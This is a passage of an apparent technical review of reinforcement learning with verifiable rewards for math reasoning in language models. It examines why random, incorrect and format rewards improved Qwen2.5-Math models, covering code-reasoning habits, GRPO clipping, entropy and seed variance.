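The very close agreement in two of the papers is also a reason for caution. The five seeds of Shi and colleagues finish in the same order under GRPO and CompPO, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the results were unrelated. VEPO's leads at 1.5 billion parameters have a standard deviation of 0.17 points, about half of what sampling noise alone should produce. Correlations estimated from three or five pairs are too uncertain to justify using fewer runs in a later experiment.

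The usual objection to repeated training is the compute it requires, and how serious this is depends on the experiment. One GRPO run by Cao and colleagues took 8,000 steps at 4.7 seconds each, or about 10.4 hours on one processor. Sixteen runs of each method would take about 345 processor-hours, or roughly two weeks on that processor. A run in *Spurious Rewards* took 192 processor-hours, so sixteen runs per method would take 6,144 processor-hours and 99 runs per method would take about 38,000. Fu and colleagues put their entire project, including tuning and all baselines, at just over 25,000 processor-hours.

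With four runs in total, running the baseline and the new method twice each gives a more precise comparison than running the baseline three times and the new method once. The standard error of the difference is σ in the first case and 1.15σ in the second. Shan and colleagues estimate that a GenAC run takes about 4.5 times as much computation as a GRPO run. Even so, their four additional baseline runs together used more computation than a second GenAC run would have.

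Khatri and colleagues repeated one recipe three times and applied its margin of error to single runs of other recipes. This makes large experiments practical, but it assumes that all the recipes vary by a similar amount. That assumption can fail badly. In stability tests by Shi and colleagues, 10 of 12 CompPO runs were stable, compared with only 3 of 12 PPO runs.

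## The experiment with random and incorrect rewards

A gain that recurs in every training run may still not come from the information in the reward. Shao and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones while keeping the training algorithm and settings the same. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained with GRPO for 300 steps. The training questions came from the DeepScaleR dataset, which Chen and colleagues describe as a selection from AMC, AIME and two other collections.

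### Five rewards and their results

Every rollout received a reward of 1 or 0, under one of five rules:

- **Correct answer:** the final answer had to match the reference solution.
- **Majority vote:** before training, the untrained model answered each question 64 times. Its most common answer then served as the label, whether right or wrong.
- **Format:** any response with something inside an answer box earned the reward.
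- **Random:** each response had a fixed chance of a reward, set at one half in the main experiment.
- **Incorrect:** Shao and colleagues kept only the questions whose majority-vote label was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched the wrong label.

The run with incorrect rewards therefore used a different set of training questions as well as different labels. Questions on which a model's most common answer is wrong are probably harder than average, so this run is not perfectly comparable with the others.

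The table gives gains on MATH-500 in percentage points. The May 2025 figures come from *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects in which co-author Nathan Lambert described the first release of the results. The other two columns come from the June 2025 paper.

| Reward | First release, May 2025 | Paper, step 150 | Paper, step 300 |
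|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 24.6 | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 23.2 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | 21.2 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Format | 19.8 | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| Random | 15.8 | 15.6 | 21.4 |

Three of the rewards had produced nearly all of their gains by step 150. Between steps 150 and 300, the model trained with the format reward lost about eight points, while the one trained with random rewards gained about six. Format was well ahead of random at step 150 but behind it at step 300, so a paper's ranking of the two would have depended on when it stopped training. Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment with several training seeds and found consistent improvement, so the gain was not due to a single lucky run. All these gains are measured from the 49.4% starting score that Chandak and colleagues criticised as too low, so they overstate the improvement over a well-prompted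 model.

The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with all five rewards, though random rewards took more than 100 steps to have an effect and added only 4.9 points on AMC. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the paper's text lists the same gain on AMC as on MATH-500 for each of the format, incorrect and random rewards, which is probably a copying error.

### Smaller gains on AIME 2025

On AIME 2024, with eight answers per question, correct rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 15.3 points. Format rewards raised it by 10.3, and incorrect and random rewards by 10.2 each. On AIME 2025, correct rewards were still clearly better than the others, whose effects ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. A gain of 4.5 points is less than one and a half of the test's 30 questions. Shao and colleagues warn that differences below about two points may not be meaningful on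 a test this small.

The 2025 questions came out after every model in the study had been released. Shao and colleagues suggest that these questions are less like what Qwen learned in its original training, so that rewards which only bring out existing knowledge no longer help. Memorised answers to older questions would produce a similar pattern.

### Results on other model families

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, two versions of OLMo2-7B and four Llama models. Both Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, even when the labels were wrong. The OLMo models' scores stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards and rose significantly only with correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with correct and majority-vote rewards, which carry information about the answer, but not with spurious ones.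 Across families, smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards.

With the same code and rewards, most non-Qwen models showed no improvement or got worse, so these results count against the idea that any GRPO training improves any model. Models from the same family tended to respond alike, which suggests that the outcome also depends on a model's earlier training.

Three further models had already gone through reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B barely improved with any reward tested, including rewards for correct answers. The third, a Llama model called Tulu 3, made small gains with correct rewards. A model that does not respond to correct rewards reveals little about spurious ones, so a spurious-reward experiment also needs a run with correct rewards.

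### One-example and test-time training on other models

The same concern applies to published methods that use very little supervision. Shao and colleagues tested two of them on ten models. The first trains a model on the single wind-pressure problem. The second, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains a model on the test questions without their answers and rewards answers that match the model's current majority vote. Both methods produced strong gains on Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5 models, comparable with those from correct rewards. With few exceptions, neither method improved models from other families.

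The one-example failures are weaker evidence than they look because Shao and colleagues simplified the method. They left out a term in the training objective that keeps the model's choices varied, which the method's inventors had found helpful. They also used the same problem for every model, although the inventors had suggested that different models might need different problems. Their version brought Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8% on MATH-500, while the inventors' released model scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. If the simplifications caused this 16-point gap, they could also have prevented a gain on Llama or OLMo. For TTRL, Shao and colleagues used the published code and settings but did not search widely for settings that suited the new models.

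These experiments show that the methods do not transfer without adjustment. In the summary of the 2026 conference version, Shao and colleagues recommend testing new methods on several model families and using spurious rewards as a control.

### Python that the model cannot run

Shao and colleagues read the Qwen models' solutions to explain why these models were different. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run code. It wrote a program, then the output it predicted, and continued from there. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning and detect it by searching for the word "python".

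In one example, the model was asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short program for the distance formula and predicted the output as 10.816653826391969, which matches √117 to 14 decimal places. It then simplified the exact answer to 3√13. The model's predictions are sometimes wrong, however. When asked to write 999 in base six, it wrote a sensible program but predicted an output of 4323 instead of 4343.

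The model's habit of writing code depended on the wording of the question. When Shao and colleagues changed 999 to 1000, the model wrote similar code and got the answer right. When they asked how to express 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, it solved the problem in ordinary language without code. They infer that the model had seen many code-assisted solutions to familiar kinds of question during its original training.

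The next table shows how often four models wrote Python before training, and how accurate their MATH-500 answers were with and without it.

| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

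For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first version of the paper gives the accuracy without Python as 28.0% in its text and 35.0% in its table. The model used Python in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, so only 28.0% fits its overall score of 49.4% (0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4). The 35.0% in the table is probably a mistake, because it is also the share of answers without Python.

Only four of the models wrote any Python. Both Qwen2.5-Math models did much better with it than without it, and the other two did worse. The evidence for OLMo2-7B-SFT is weak because it used Python in only ten of its 500 answers (2%), and four of those were right.

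During training, the share of answers containing Python rose along with accuracy. It reached about 90% within 15 steps with the majority-vote, format and incorrect rewards. With random rewards it rose more slowly, eventually reaching 95.6%. With correct rewards it rose sharply at first, then fell as the model became more accurate when answering in ordinary language.

The larger share of Python answers cannot by itself explain the gain from random rewards. If answers with and without Python had each kept their original accuracy, raising the Python share from 65.0% to 95.6% would have increased the score by 10.1 points, to 59.5%, but the measured gain was 21.4 points. Either answers of at least one type became more accurate, or the model switched to Python mainly on questions where doing so helped most.

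### Which questions supplied the extra correct answers

Shao and colleagues compared the model's answers before training and at step 150, and sorted the 500 questions by whether each answer used Python. The table converts their percentages into net changes in the number of correct answers, with the number of questions in brackets. The paper's chart misprints some group sizes for the incorrect and random rewards, so the table uses the sizes that reproduce the chart's totals.

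| Reward | Python both times | Python, then prose | Prose, then Python | Prose both times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +14 (165) | +32 (160) | +36 (72) | +62 (103) | +144 |
| Majority vote | +24 (243) | +14 (82) | +68 (119) | +29 (56) | +135 |
| Format | +21 (314) | −2 (11) | +83 (152) | +8 (23) | +110 |
| Incorrect | +28 (301) | +4 (24) | +71 (129) | +18 (46) | +121 |
| Random | −9 (268) | +7 (57) | +64 (142) | +16 (33) | +78 |

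After training with random rewards, the model gave 78 more correct answers, 64 of them (82%) on questions where it had switched from prose to Python. On questions that it answered with Python both before and after training, it gave nine fewer correct answers. Training with random rewards thus made the model use Python more often but not more accurately. With correct rewards, by contrast, the largest part of the gain came from questions that the model answered in prose both times, and by step 150 it used Python in fewer than half of its answers.

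Averaged over all five rewards, switches from prose to Python account for 58.3% of the gain, and for 78.7% in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B gave worse answers in Python than in prose, and 93.9% of its gain came from questions on which it stopped using Python. Shao and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement comes from choosing a strategy the model already handles well.

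This breakdown does not establish that Python caused the improvement. With random rewards, accuracy also rose from 45.5% to 93.9% on the 33 questions that the model answered in prose both times, which Python cannot explain. The untrained model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and Shao and colleagues observe that its Python answers usually avoided this. Switching to Python may therefore have helped partly because it led the model to finish its answers.

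### Prompting for Python, rewarding it and penalising it

To test for cause and effect, Shao and colleagues changed how often models used Python and measured the result. In the simplest test, which involved no training, they made each model begin its answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Change in score | Usual opening | Forced Python opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
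| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 36.8 | 8.2 |

Starting Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers with one sentence about using Python produced a gain 70% as large as the 21.4 points from random rewards. This supports the explanation that random rewards reinforce the model's existing habit of using Python. The same sentence lowered the scores of most other models, which also fits, since a model without a reliable Python habit should not benefit from starting that way.

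However, the forced sentence probably does more than change how often a model writes Python. Qwen2.5-7B already used Python in 92.2% of its answers, with an accuracy of 39.9%. If the sentence had only moved the remaining answers to Python, the score should have stayed near 40%, but it fell to 22.2%. A paragraph of meaningless placeholder text also raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points, more than the Python sentence did. So the sentence caused the 15-point gain, but the use of Python may not explain all of it.

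The next test trained models with a reward for any response containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used Python in more than 99% of its answers. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they did with the forced opening, while other models improved little. The experiment shows that a reward with no information about correctness can raise the score if it encourages a useful habit. It is less conclusive about whether using Python caused the improvement, because this model also improves when the rewards are random.

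The opposite test asks whether the gains survive without Python. Shao and colleagues combined several of the original rewards with a penalty, so that a response earned a reward only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depended on the original reward:

- Format rewards stopped improving the model, which suggests that their benefit had depended on Python.
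- Incorrect labels produced the same gain on MATH-500 as before. Their gains on AMC and AIME were smaller but did not disappear.
- Correct rewards still improved the model.

Incorrect labels thus still raise the MATH-500 score when training prevents the model from switching to Python, even though those switches supplied more than half of the gain in the ordinary run.

The penalty helped OLMo2-7B-SFT, which relied on Python but used it badly. Format and incorrect rewards had lowered the model's score when used alone, but raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points when combined with the penalty. Changing which of a model's habits a spurious reward favours can therefore reverse the reward's effect.

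The paper reports no such test for random rewards. A penalty for Python would make the reward depend on what the model wrote, so it would no longer be random. For random rewards, the evidence for the Python explanation comes from the breakdown by question, the forced opening and the "python" reward. If the 15 points from the forced opening measure the effect of Python, 6.4 of the 21.4 points remain unexplained.

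Avoiding repetition may explain some of the gain that code reasoning does not. Shao and colleagues trained models with a reward of 0 for any response that repeated a string more than ten times and 1 for every other response. This improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC but had little or no benefit elsewhere. They present code reasoning as one of several habits that training can easily bring out, not as a complete explanation.

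### How incorrect labels can teach

Training on wrong labels can help a model even though it makes the wrong answers more likely, and Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, many of the wrong labels are close to the truth, so the reasoning that leads to them is mostly sound. For example, the answer 4323 for 999 in base six comes from the right method with a slip in one digit. Second, the labels work partly as a format reward, because a response can match a label only if it reaches a final answer that the checker can extract. In their slides, they add that a few of the supposedly wrong labels were variants of the correct answer that the extraction program had failed to recognise.

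Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, six give the wrong answer that serves as the label, two give the correct answer, and eight repeat themselves and never finish. The six matching rollouts have an advantage of about +1.29 and the other ten about −0.77. The update discourages the two correct answers, which is harmful, but it also discourages the eight unfinished rollouts. Learning to finish can improve results on every question in the test, while the wrong answer to this question is of little use elsewhere.

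Labels can have this effect only if the model sometimes produces them. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the model can generate from those it cannot. If no rollout matches the label, the question does not affect the update. If some do match, training steers the model towards the wrong answer, which makes these labels more harmful. Shao and colleagues took their labels from the model's own most common answers, so all of them were of the more harmful kind, and they still measured a gain of 24.1 points. Arbitrary wrong numbers would probably have produced almost no training.

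Other models tolerate incorrect labels when most labels are correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels replaced, test scores in most settings stayed close to those from clean data. On the MATH dataset, however, Llama's training rewards rose almost as fast with heavily corrupted labels as with correct ones, a sign that it was memorising the labels.

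The two proposed reasons are hard to separate with the existing results. At step 150, incorrect labels had added 24.2 points and format rewards 22.0, which is consistent with wrong labels working mainly as a format reward. But with the Python penalty, incorrect labels still helped after format rewards no longer did. Wrong labels must therefore do more than encourage the model to box an answer, plausibly by favoring nearly correct reasoning.

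### Why random rewards are a different case

None of this applies to random rewards. Lambert explains in Interconnects that the random reward, a coin flip, is the only one in the experiment whose advantages do not depend on what the model writes. Majority-vote, format and incorrect rewards still favour some responses over others.

GRPO penalises unrewarded answers, so Shao and colleagues reject the explanation that random rewards favour Python simply because most of the model's answers, and therefore most of the rewarded ones, use it. Suppose ten answers in a group of 16 use Python and six use only prose. On average, coin flips will reward five of the Python answers and penalise the other five, and will reward three of the prose answers and penalise the other three. The rewards and penalties therefore cancel out within each type. The same argument rules out the idea that random rewards work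 because most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct.

More generally, the advantages in a group always add up to zero, since each measures the distance from the group's mean. If all rollouts have the same chance of a reward regardless of their content, each must have the same expected advantage, and the only value that adds up to zero is zero:

E[A₁ + … + A_G] = G × E[A] = 0, so E[A] = 0

In any group, the coin flips will reward one type of answer more than others by chance, so the model still changes at each step. But these changes are not consistently in any one direction, so on their own they should produce random drift instead of steady improvement.

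Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of a reward. Probabilities of 0.001, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 all led to gains of 15 to 20 points on MATH-500, though at different speeds. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected when every rollout gets the same reward. This control shows that the improvement does not come from some other part of the training program.

The result for 0.001 is the most surprising. At that rate, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain any reward, so about one question in a batch of 64 influences the update, and more than a third of batches contain no reward at all. Dividing by the standard deviation partly compensates for this, because a single rewarded rollout among 16 has an advantage of about +3.87, compared with about +1 in an evenly split group. Even so, such a large and lasting gain from so few groups should be repeated with several seeds before anyone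 relies on it.

If the rewards push in no particular direction, either another part of the algorithm supplies one or the gains owe more to chance than the repeated runs suggest. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in their June 2025 abstract. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to clipping in GRPO, which they say creates a bias that can strengthen habits the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information.

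## Whether clipping explains gains from random rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 21 points on MATH-500 when trained with coin-flip rewards. These rewards give every rollout an average advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel out over many steps and leave the score roughly unchanged. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping prevents this cancellation by strengthening whatever the model already tends to write. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in December 2025 and rejected it.

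Whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards affects how to read other RLVR results. If it does, part of any improvement from GRPO could come from the algorithm instead of the reward, and that part would recur in every run. If the gains come from random drift, they should shrink or disappear when researchers average over enough training seeds.

### How clipping leaves an average push

Shao and colleagues start from the gradient of one token's contribution to the training objective. This gradient is zero where clipping takes effect and A∇ρ elsewhere. Here A is the rollout's advantage, ρ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and ∇ρ is the direction of parameter change that raises the token's probability.

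| Ratio ρ | Gradient if A is positive | Gradient if A is negative | Average under random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − ε | A∇ρ | 0 | +μ∇ρ |
| Between the limits | A∇ρ | A∇ρ | 0 |
| Above 1 + ε | 0 | A∇ρ | −μ∇ρ |

μ is the probability of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of a positive advantage. The average advantage is zero, so positive advantages contribute +μ to it and negative ones −μ. These contributions cancel within the clipping limits, but outside them clipping removes one and leaves the other. For coin-flip rewards in groups of 16, μ is about 0.48.

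Suppose updates on other rollouts have raised a token's probability past its upper clipping limit. If the token's own rollout happens to have a positive advantage, clipping blocks any further increase, but if the advantage is negative, the update lowers the probability as usual. On average, this lowers the probability. By the same reasoning, when the probability is below the lower limit, the average effect is to raise it.

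This calculation holds only if the reward is independent of the ratio, which is practically true in the standard configuration. Each rollout is used in only one of the eight updates per batch, so its reward has not affected the model before that update.

### A likely token and an unlikely one

The push described so far only returns probabilities to their permitted range. It favours likely tokens because the range is proportional to the starting probability. With ε at 0.2, a token with a starting probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore can't lower this token's probability, but can raise it if it falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024 and a lower limit of 0.016, so clipping can push it in either direction. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping keeps unlikely tokens from gaining much probability,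 and so makes the model favour outputs it was already likely to produce.

A language model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the other scores stay fixed, the 2% token reaches its upper clipping limit when its score rises by 0.19 and its lower limit when its score falls by 0.23. The 85% token reaches its lower limit only after a fall of 0.98. Clipping therefore acts mainly on unlikely tokens and rarely on likely ones. For unlikely tokens, the upper limit is slightly closer than the lower one, and the push at the upper limit is about one and a half times as strong. The net effect is a small downward push on unlikely tokens, which leaves more probability for the likely ones. Each new batch resets the reference probabilities, so this effect can build up.

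Whether clipping improves a model's score depends on which habits it strengthens. For Qwen2.5-Math models, Shao and colleagues point to reasoning in Python, which these models do often and well, while *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to memorised answers. A model whose usual approach works badly should gain nothing or get worse, which would explain why random rewards failed on most other models.

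### Training with clipping disabled

Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. They removed it from the training objective, used all 1,024 rollouts of a batch in a single update, or reduced the batch to 128 rollouts and again made a single update. The last two methods work because clipping never takes effect when there is only one update per batch.

With clipping, the model's score improved consistently across several seeds. Its use of Python and the average probability of the tokens in its rollouts also rose. Without clipping, the token probabilities stayed roughly constant and the score did not improve meaningfully on average, but the runs differed greatly. When the researchers deleted clipping from the objective, some seeds reached high scores and others declined. In the two versions that avoided clipping by making only one update per batch of rollouts, scores stayed close to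 where they started.

The single-update versions are a weaker test because they made only one eighth as many updates per step. Training for longer partly makes up for this. A 650-step run includes as many updates as about 81 steps of the standard configuration, and the main random-reward run had already improved by that point. Removing clipping from the objective is a fairer comparison because it keeps the number of updates the same, but its results depended most on the seed.

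Clipping does not easily explain another of their results, in which the model gained 15 to 20 points even though each rollout had only a 0.001 chance of a reward. At that rate, about 73% of batches contain at most one question whose rollouts received different rewards. Clipping only takes effect after an earlier update on the same batch has changed the model, so if the rollouts for each question stay together in one update, it has almost no effect in those batches. The gain came either from clipping in the remaining batches or from something else.

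### Four algorithms and two equal choices

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in the online article *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, used random rewards to compare training algorithms. Under such rewards no behaviour is better than any other, so an algorithm that follows the true gradient should leave the average score flat. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms:

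- RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts. It estimates the true gradient without bias.
- REBEL takes pairs of answers and adjusts the model so that the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference between their rewards.
- PPO and GRPO both use clipping.

RLOO and REBEL left performance flat with random rewards and improved it with correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably even with random rewards, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. Of those two, only clipping can bias the updates in a particular direction, since the average advantage under random rewards is zero whether or not it is divided by the standard deviation.

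They also ran a test without language, using a two-armed bandit, a standard test in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options, here with the same expected reward. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start, whereas REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, showed no such preference. The derivation above predicts this. If the options start at 85% and 15%, the less likely one reaches its upper limit at 18%, while the more likely one can't reach its limit because it is above 100%.

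The bandit is good evidence that clipping can favour existing choices. The language-model runs give less support to Shao and colleagues' explanation, because a push towards useful habits should have improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B with most seeds. But Chen and colleagues note that Oertell and colleagues used different settings from *Spurious Rewards*. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, halved the batch size and used one fifth of the learning rate. A smaller learning rate moves the ratios less, so clipping occurs less often.

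### Repeated runs with and without clipping

Chen and colleagues followed the settings of *Spurious Rewards* more closely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DeepScaleR questions with coin-flip rewards, groups of 16, an ε of 0.2, the same learning rate and no drift penalty. They repeated the training with and without clipping. Unclipped runs often improved on MATH-500, and some clipped runs declined.

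Chen and colleagues also tightened the clipping limit to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs for each setting. Some runs failed to improve. The successful ones ended at roughly 70% regardless of the limit, though they varied less under tighter clipping. If clipping produced the gain, tighter limits should produce it faster or more often, but they report no such pattern. With groups of 8 instead of 16, most runs improved but training was less stable.

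Clipping also affected very few tokens, about 0.1% on average and never more than 0.2%. The average is roughly four tokens in an answer of 4,096. Clipping could still have a large effect, but only if those few tokens strongly influenced how the answer continued, for example by opening a block of Python.

The unclipped runs show that clipping is not necessary for a model to gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues also saw occasional high scores in their own unclipped runs. Clipping could still make a gain more likely, and testing that requires comparing success rates over many runs.

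### What the seventeen-fold bound leaves open

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. For one rollout, they compare the raw term, which is the sum of ρA over its tokens, with the clipping correction, which is the amount by which upper clipping changes that sum. Using the settings of their experiment, they calculate

average of |raw term| / average of |clipping correction| ≥ 17.15

and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

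The vertical bars in this formula discard the sign, which matters because the raw term under random rewards is large but as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages out to zero. In the derivation by Shao and colleagues, the effect of clipping does not average out. Over n rollouts, the sum of independent random pushes grows in proportion to √n, while the sum of pushes in one direction grows in proportion to n. If a consistent push is 1/17 the size of the random ones, the two sums are equal after 17² = 289 rollouts, fewer than the 1,024 in a single batch of *Spurious Rewards*. Over a run of 300 steps, which uses 307,200 rollouts, the sums are equal if the consistent push is only 1/554 the size of the random ones.

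These figures are the most favorable to clipping as an explanation, since they assume every correction points the same way. The bound also gives only a minimum for the ratio, so the real correction could be far smaller than 1/17. But the theorem limits the correction's average size and doesn't give its signed average, so it cannot rule out a small, consistent effect in one direction.

The definition of the correction also applies the upper limit to both positive and negative advantages. GRPO applies it only to positive advantages, and this asymmetry produces the push. Under the definition, random rewards would make the average correction zero, so the correction does not include the bias that Shao and colleagues derived. The bound on the correction's size still holds despite this difference.

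The number 17 is also sensitive to the lowest probability a token can have, which Chen and colleagues set at one in a million. They use one in ten million in a later calculation about entropy, and with that value their formula no longer guarantees that the raw term is larger than the correction. The experiments are therefore much better evidence against the clipping explanation than the theorem is.

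### Clipping and entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its possible answers. If answer y has probability π(y), the entropy is

H = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability across its possible outputs. With two possible answers, entropy is 0.69 nats when each has a probability of 50% and 0.42 nats when the split is 85% to 15%. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with clipping, and rose when they removed clipping.

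Whether entropy rises without clipping depends on how skewed the probabilities already are. For a choice between two options, Chen and colleagues show that small random updates lower entropy on average if the likelier option has a probability below 82.4%, and raise it if the probability is higher. Entropy forms a bell-shaped curve when plotted against the difference between the two options' scores, with its peak where the options are equally likely. Random updates are equally likely to move the difference in either direction. At the peak, a move in either direction lowers entropy. Far down the sides, a move towards the peak raises entropy more than an equal move away lowers it, so the average rises. Chen and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 500 training questions, and 358 of the questions met the general form of the condition for rising entropy.

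Their theorem for training with clipping adds a term that lowers entropy. The theorem greatly simplifies the problem by treating an answer as a single choice. With realistic values, they calculate that clipping lowers entropy by at least 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ per update, while everything else could raise it by at most about 0.5 × 10⁻⁷. Clipping therefore determines the direction of the average change in entropy, even though it affects about one token in a thousand. Their seventeen-fold bound was supposed to make small, consistent effects like this negligible.

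Both groups find that clipping makes the model more confident in what it already tends to write, but they disagree about whether the added confidence raises scores. Chen and colleagues also deny that clipping gives a learning signal. Part of what they mean is that clipping carries no information about correctness, and Shao and colleagues never claimed that it does.

Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs on DeepScaleR questions often improved while entropy was rising. When they trained the same model with clipping on harder questions from past AIME exams, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated with little improvement over 20 passes through the data. Accuracy also rose in some unclipped runs on the AIME questions and fell in others. Lower entropy, meaning greater confidence, is therefore neither necessary for a gain nor enough to produce one. Greater confidence should help when the model's most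 likely answers are mostly right and hurt when they are mostly wrong, so these results are compatible with clipping having an effect that depends on how hard the training questions are.

Studies that used informative rewards also link clipping to entropy. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) attributed part of the fall in entropy under GRPO to clipping and found that models became more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. *POPE* (2026) found that raising the clipping limit increased entropy.

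*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) comes closest to testing the one-sided rule itself. Ordinary GRPO sets no limit when a token has a positive advantage and a low ratio, or a negative advantage and a high ratio. These two cases produce the average push in the derivation. The paper's variant limits them too, and it kept entropy substantially higher during training on mathematics problems.

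### Why stronger models might gain more

If clipping does not produce the gains, something else must explain why some models benefit from random rewards. Chen and colleagues propose a model of reward misalignment. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct rollouts together receive n(1 − n/G) more than they would if each got the group's average reward. Coin flips divert some of this advantage to wrong answers. The average loss and its variance are

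E[loss] = n(G − n)/G and Var(loss) = n(G − n)/(4G)

Chen and colleagues argue that strong models have less to lose from random rewards, so they train more smoothly and are more likely to improve. They also single out groups in which rewarded wrong rollouts outnumber unrewarded correct ones. The table gives the results of their formulas for groups of 16 rollouts.

| Correct rollouts | Average loss | Standard deviation | Chance that wrongly rewarded rollouts outnumber correct ones without a reward |
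|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.87 | 96% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 12 | 3.0 | 0.87 | 1% |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0.66 | 0.03% |

The average loss is the same with 4 correct rollouts as with 12, so it does not distinguish weak models from strong ones. The last column does distinguish them, because a strong model has fewer groups of one kind. But the proof in the paper also shows that the average loss is equal in both kinds of group, so that kind is no more harmful than the other.

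A more basic problem is that random rewards remove, on average, the whole advantage that accurate rewards would have given correct rollouts. This leaves those rollouts with an average advantage of zero, whether the language model is weak or strong. The theoretical model describes how much information random rewards lose and gives some reason to expect smoother training at high accuracy, but it does not explain why accuracy should rise.

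The experiments do show larger gains in some stronger models. Chen and colleagues trained DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the same random rewards. With clipping, it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose 11 points from 65.6% in the first 100 steps, then collapsed at about step 150, when its gradients became extremely large. On the AIME training questions, this model and QwQ-32B both improved steadily early in training. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains on the DeepScaleR questions.

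The collapse shows that clipping normally prevents destructive updates, but it is not always needed for that. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) removed clipping and the probability ratio from GRPO-style training with informative rewards, and training remained stable.

The results for the two reasoning models are harder to interpret because their training runs capped answers at 8,192 tokens, far below the 32,000 that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend. The 8-billion-parameter distillation's starting score of 65.6% also looks low, since the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 84.9% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. If the cap cut off many answers, random rewards could have raised the score by making the model finish sooner, without improving its mathematics.

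Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the misalignment model directly. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from early in the next stage, when the Allen Institute trained it on more carefully selected data. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems. Mao and colleagues then trained both checkpoints on each set, with identical random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs. Both checkpoints therefore received the same number of wrongly rewarded answers.

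| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

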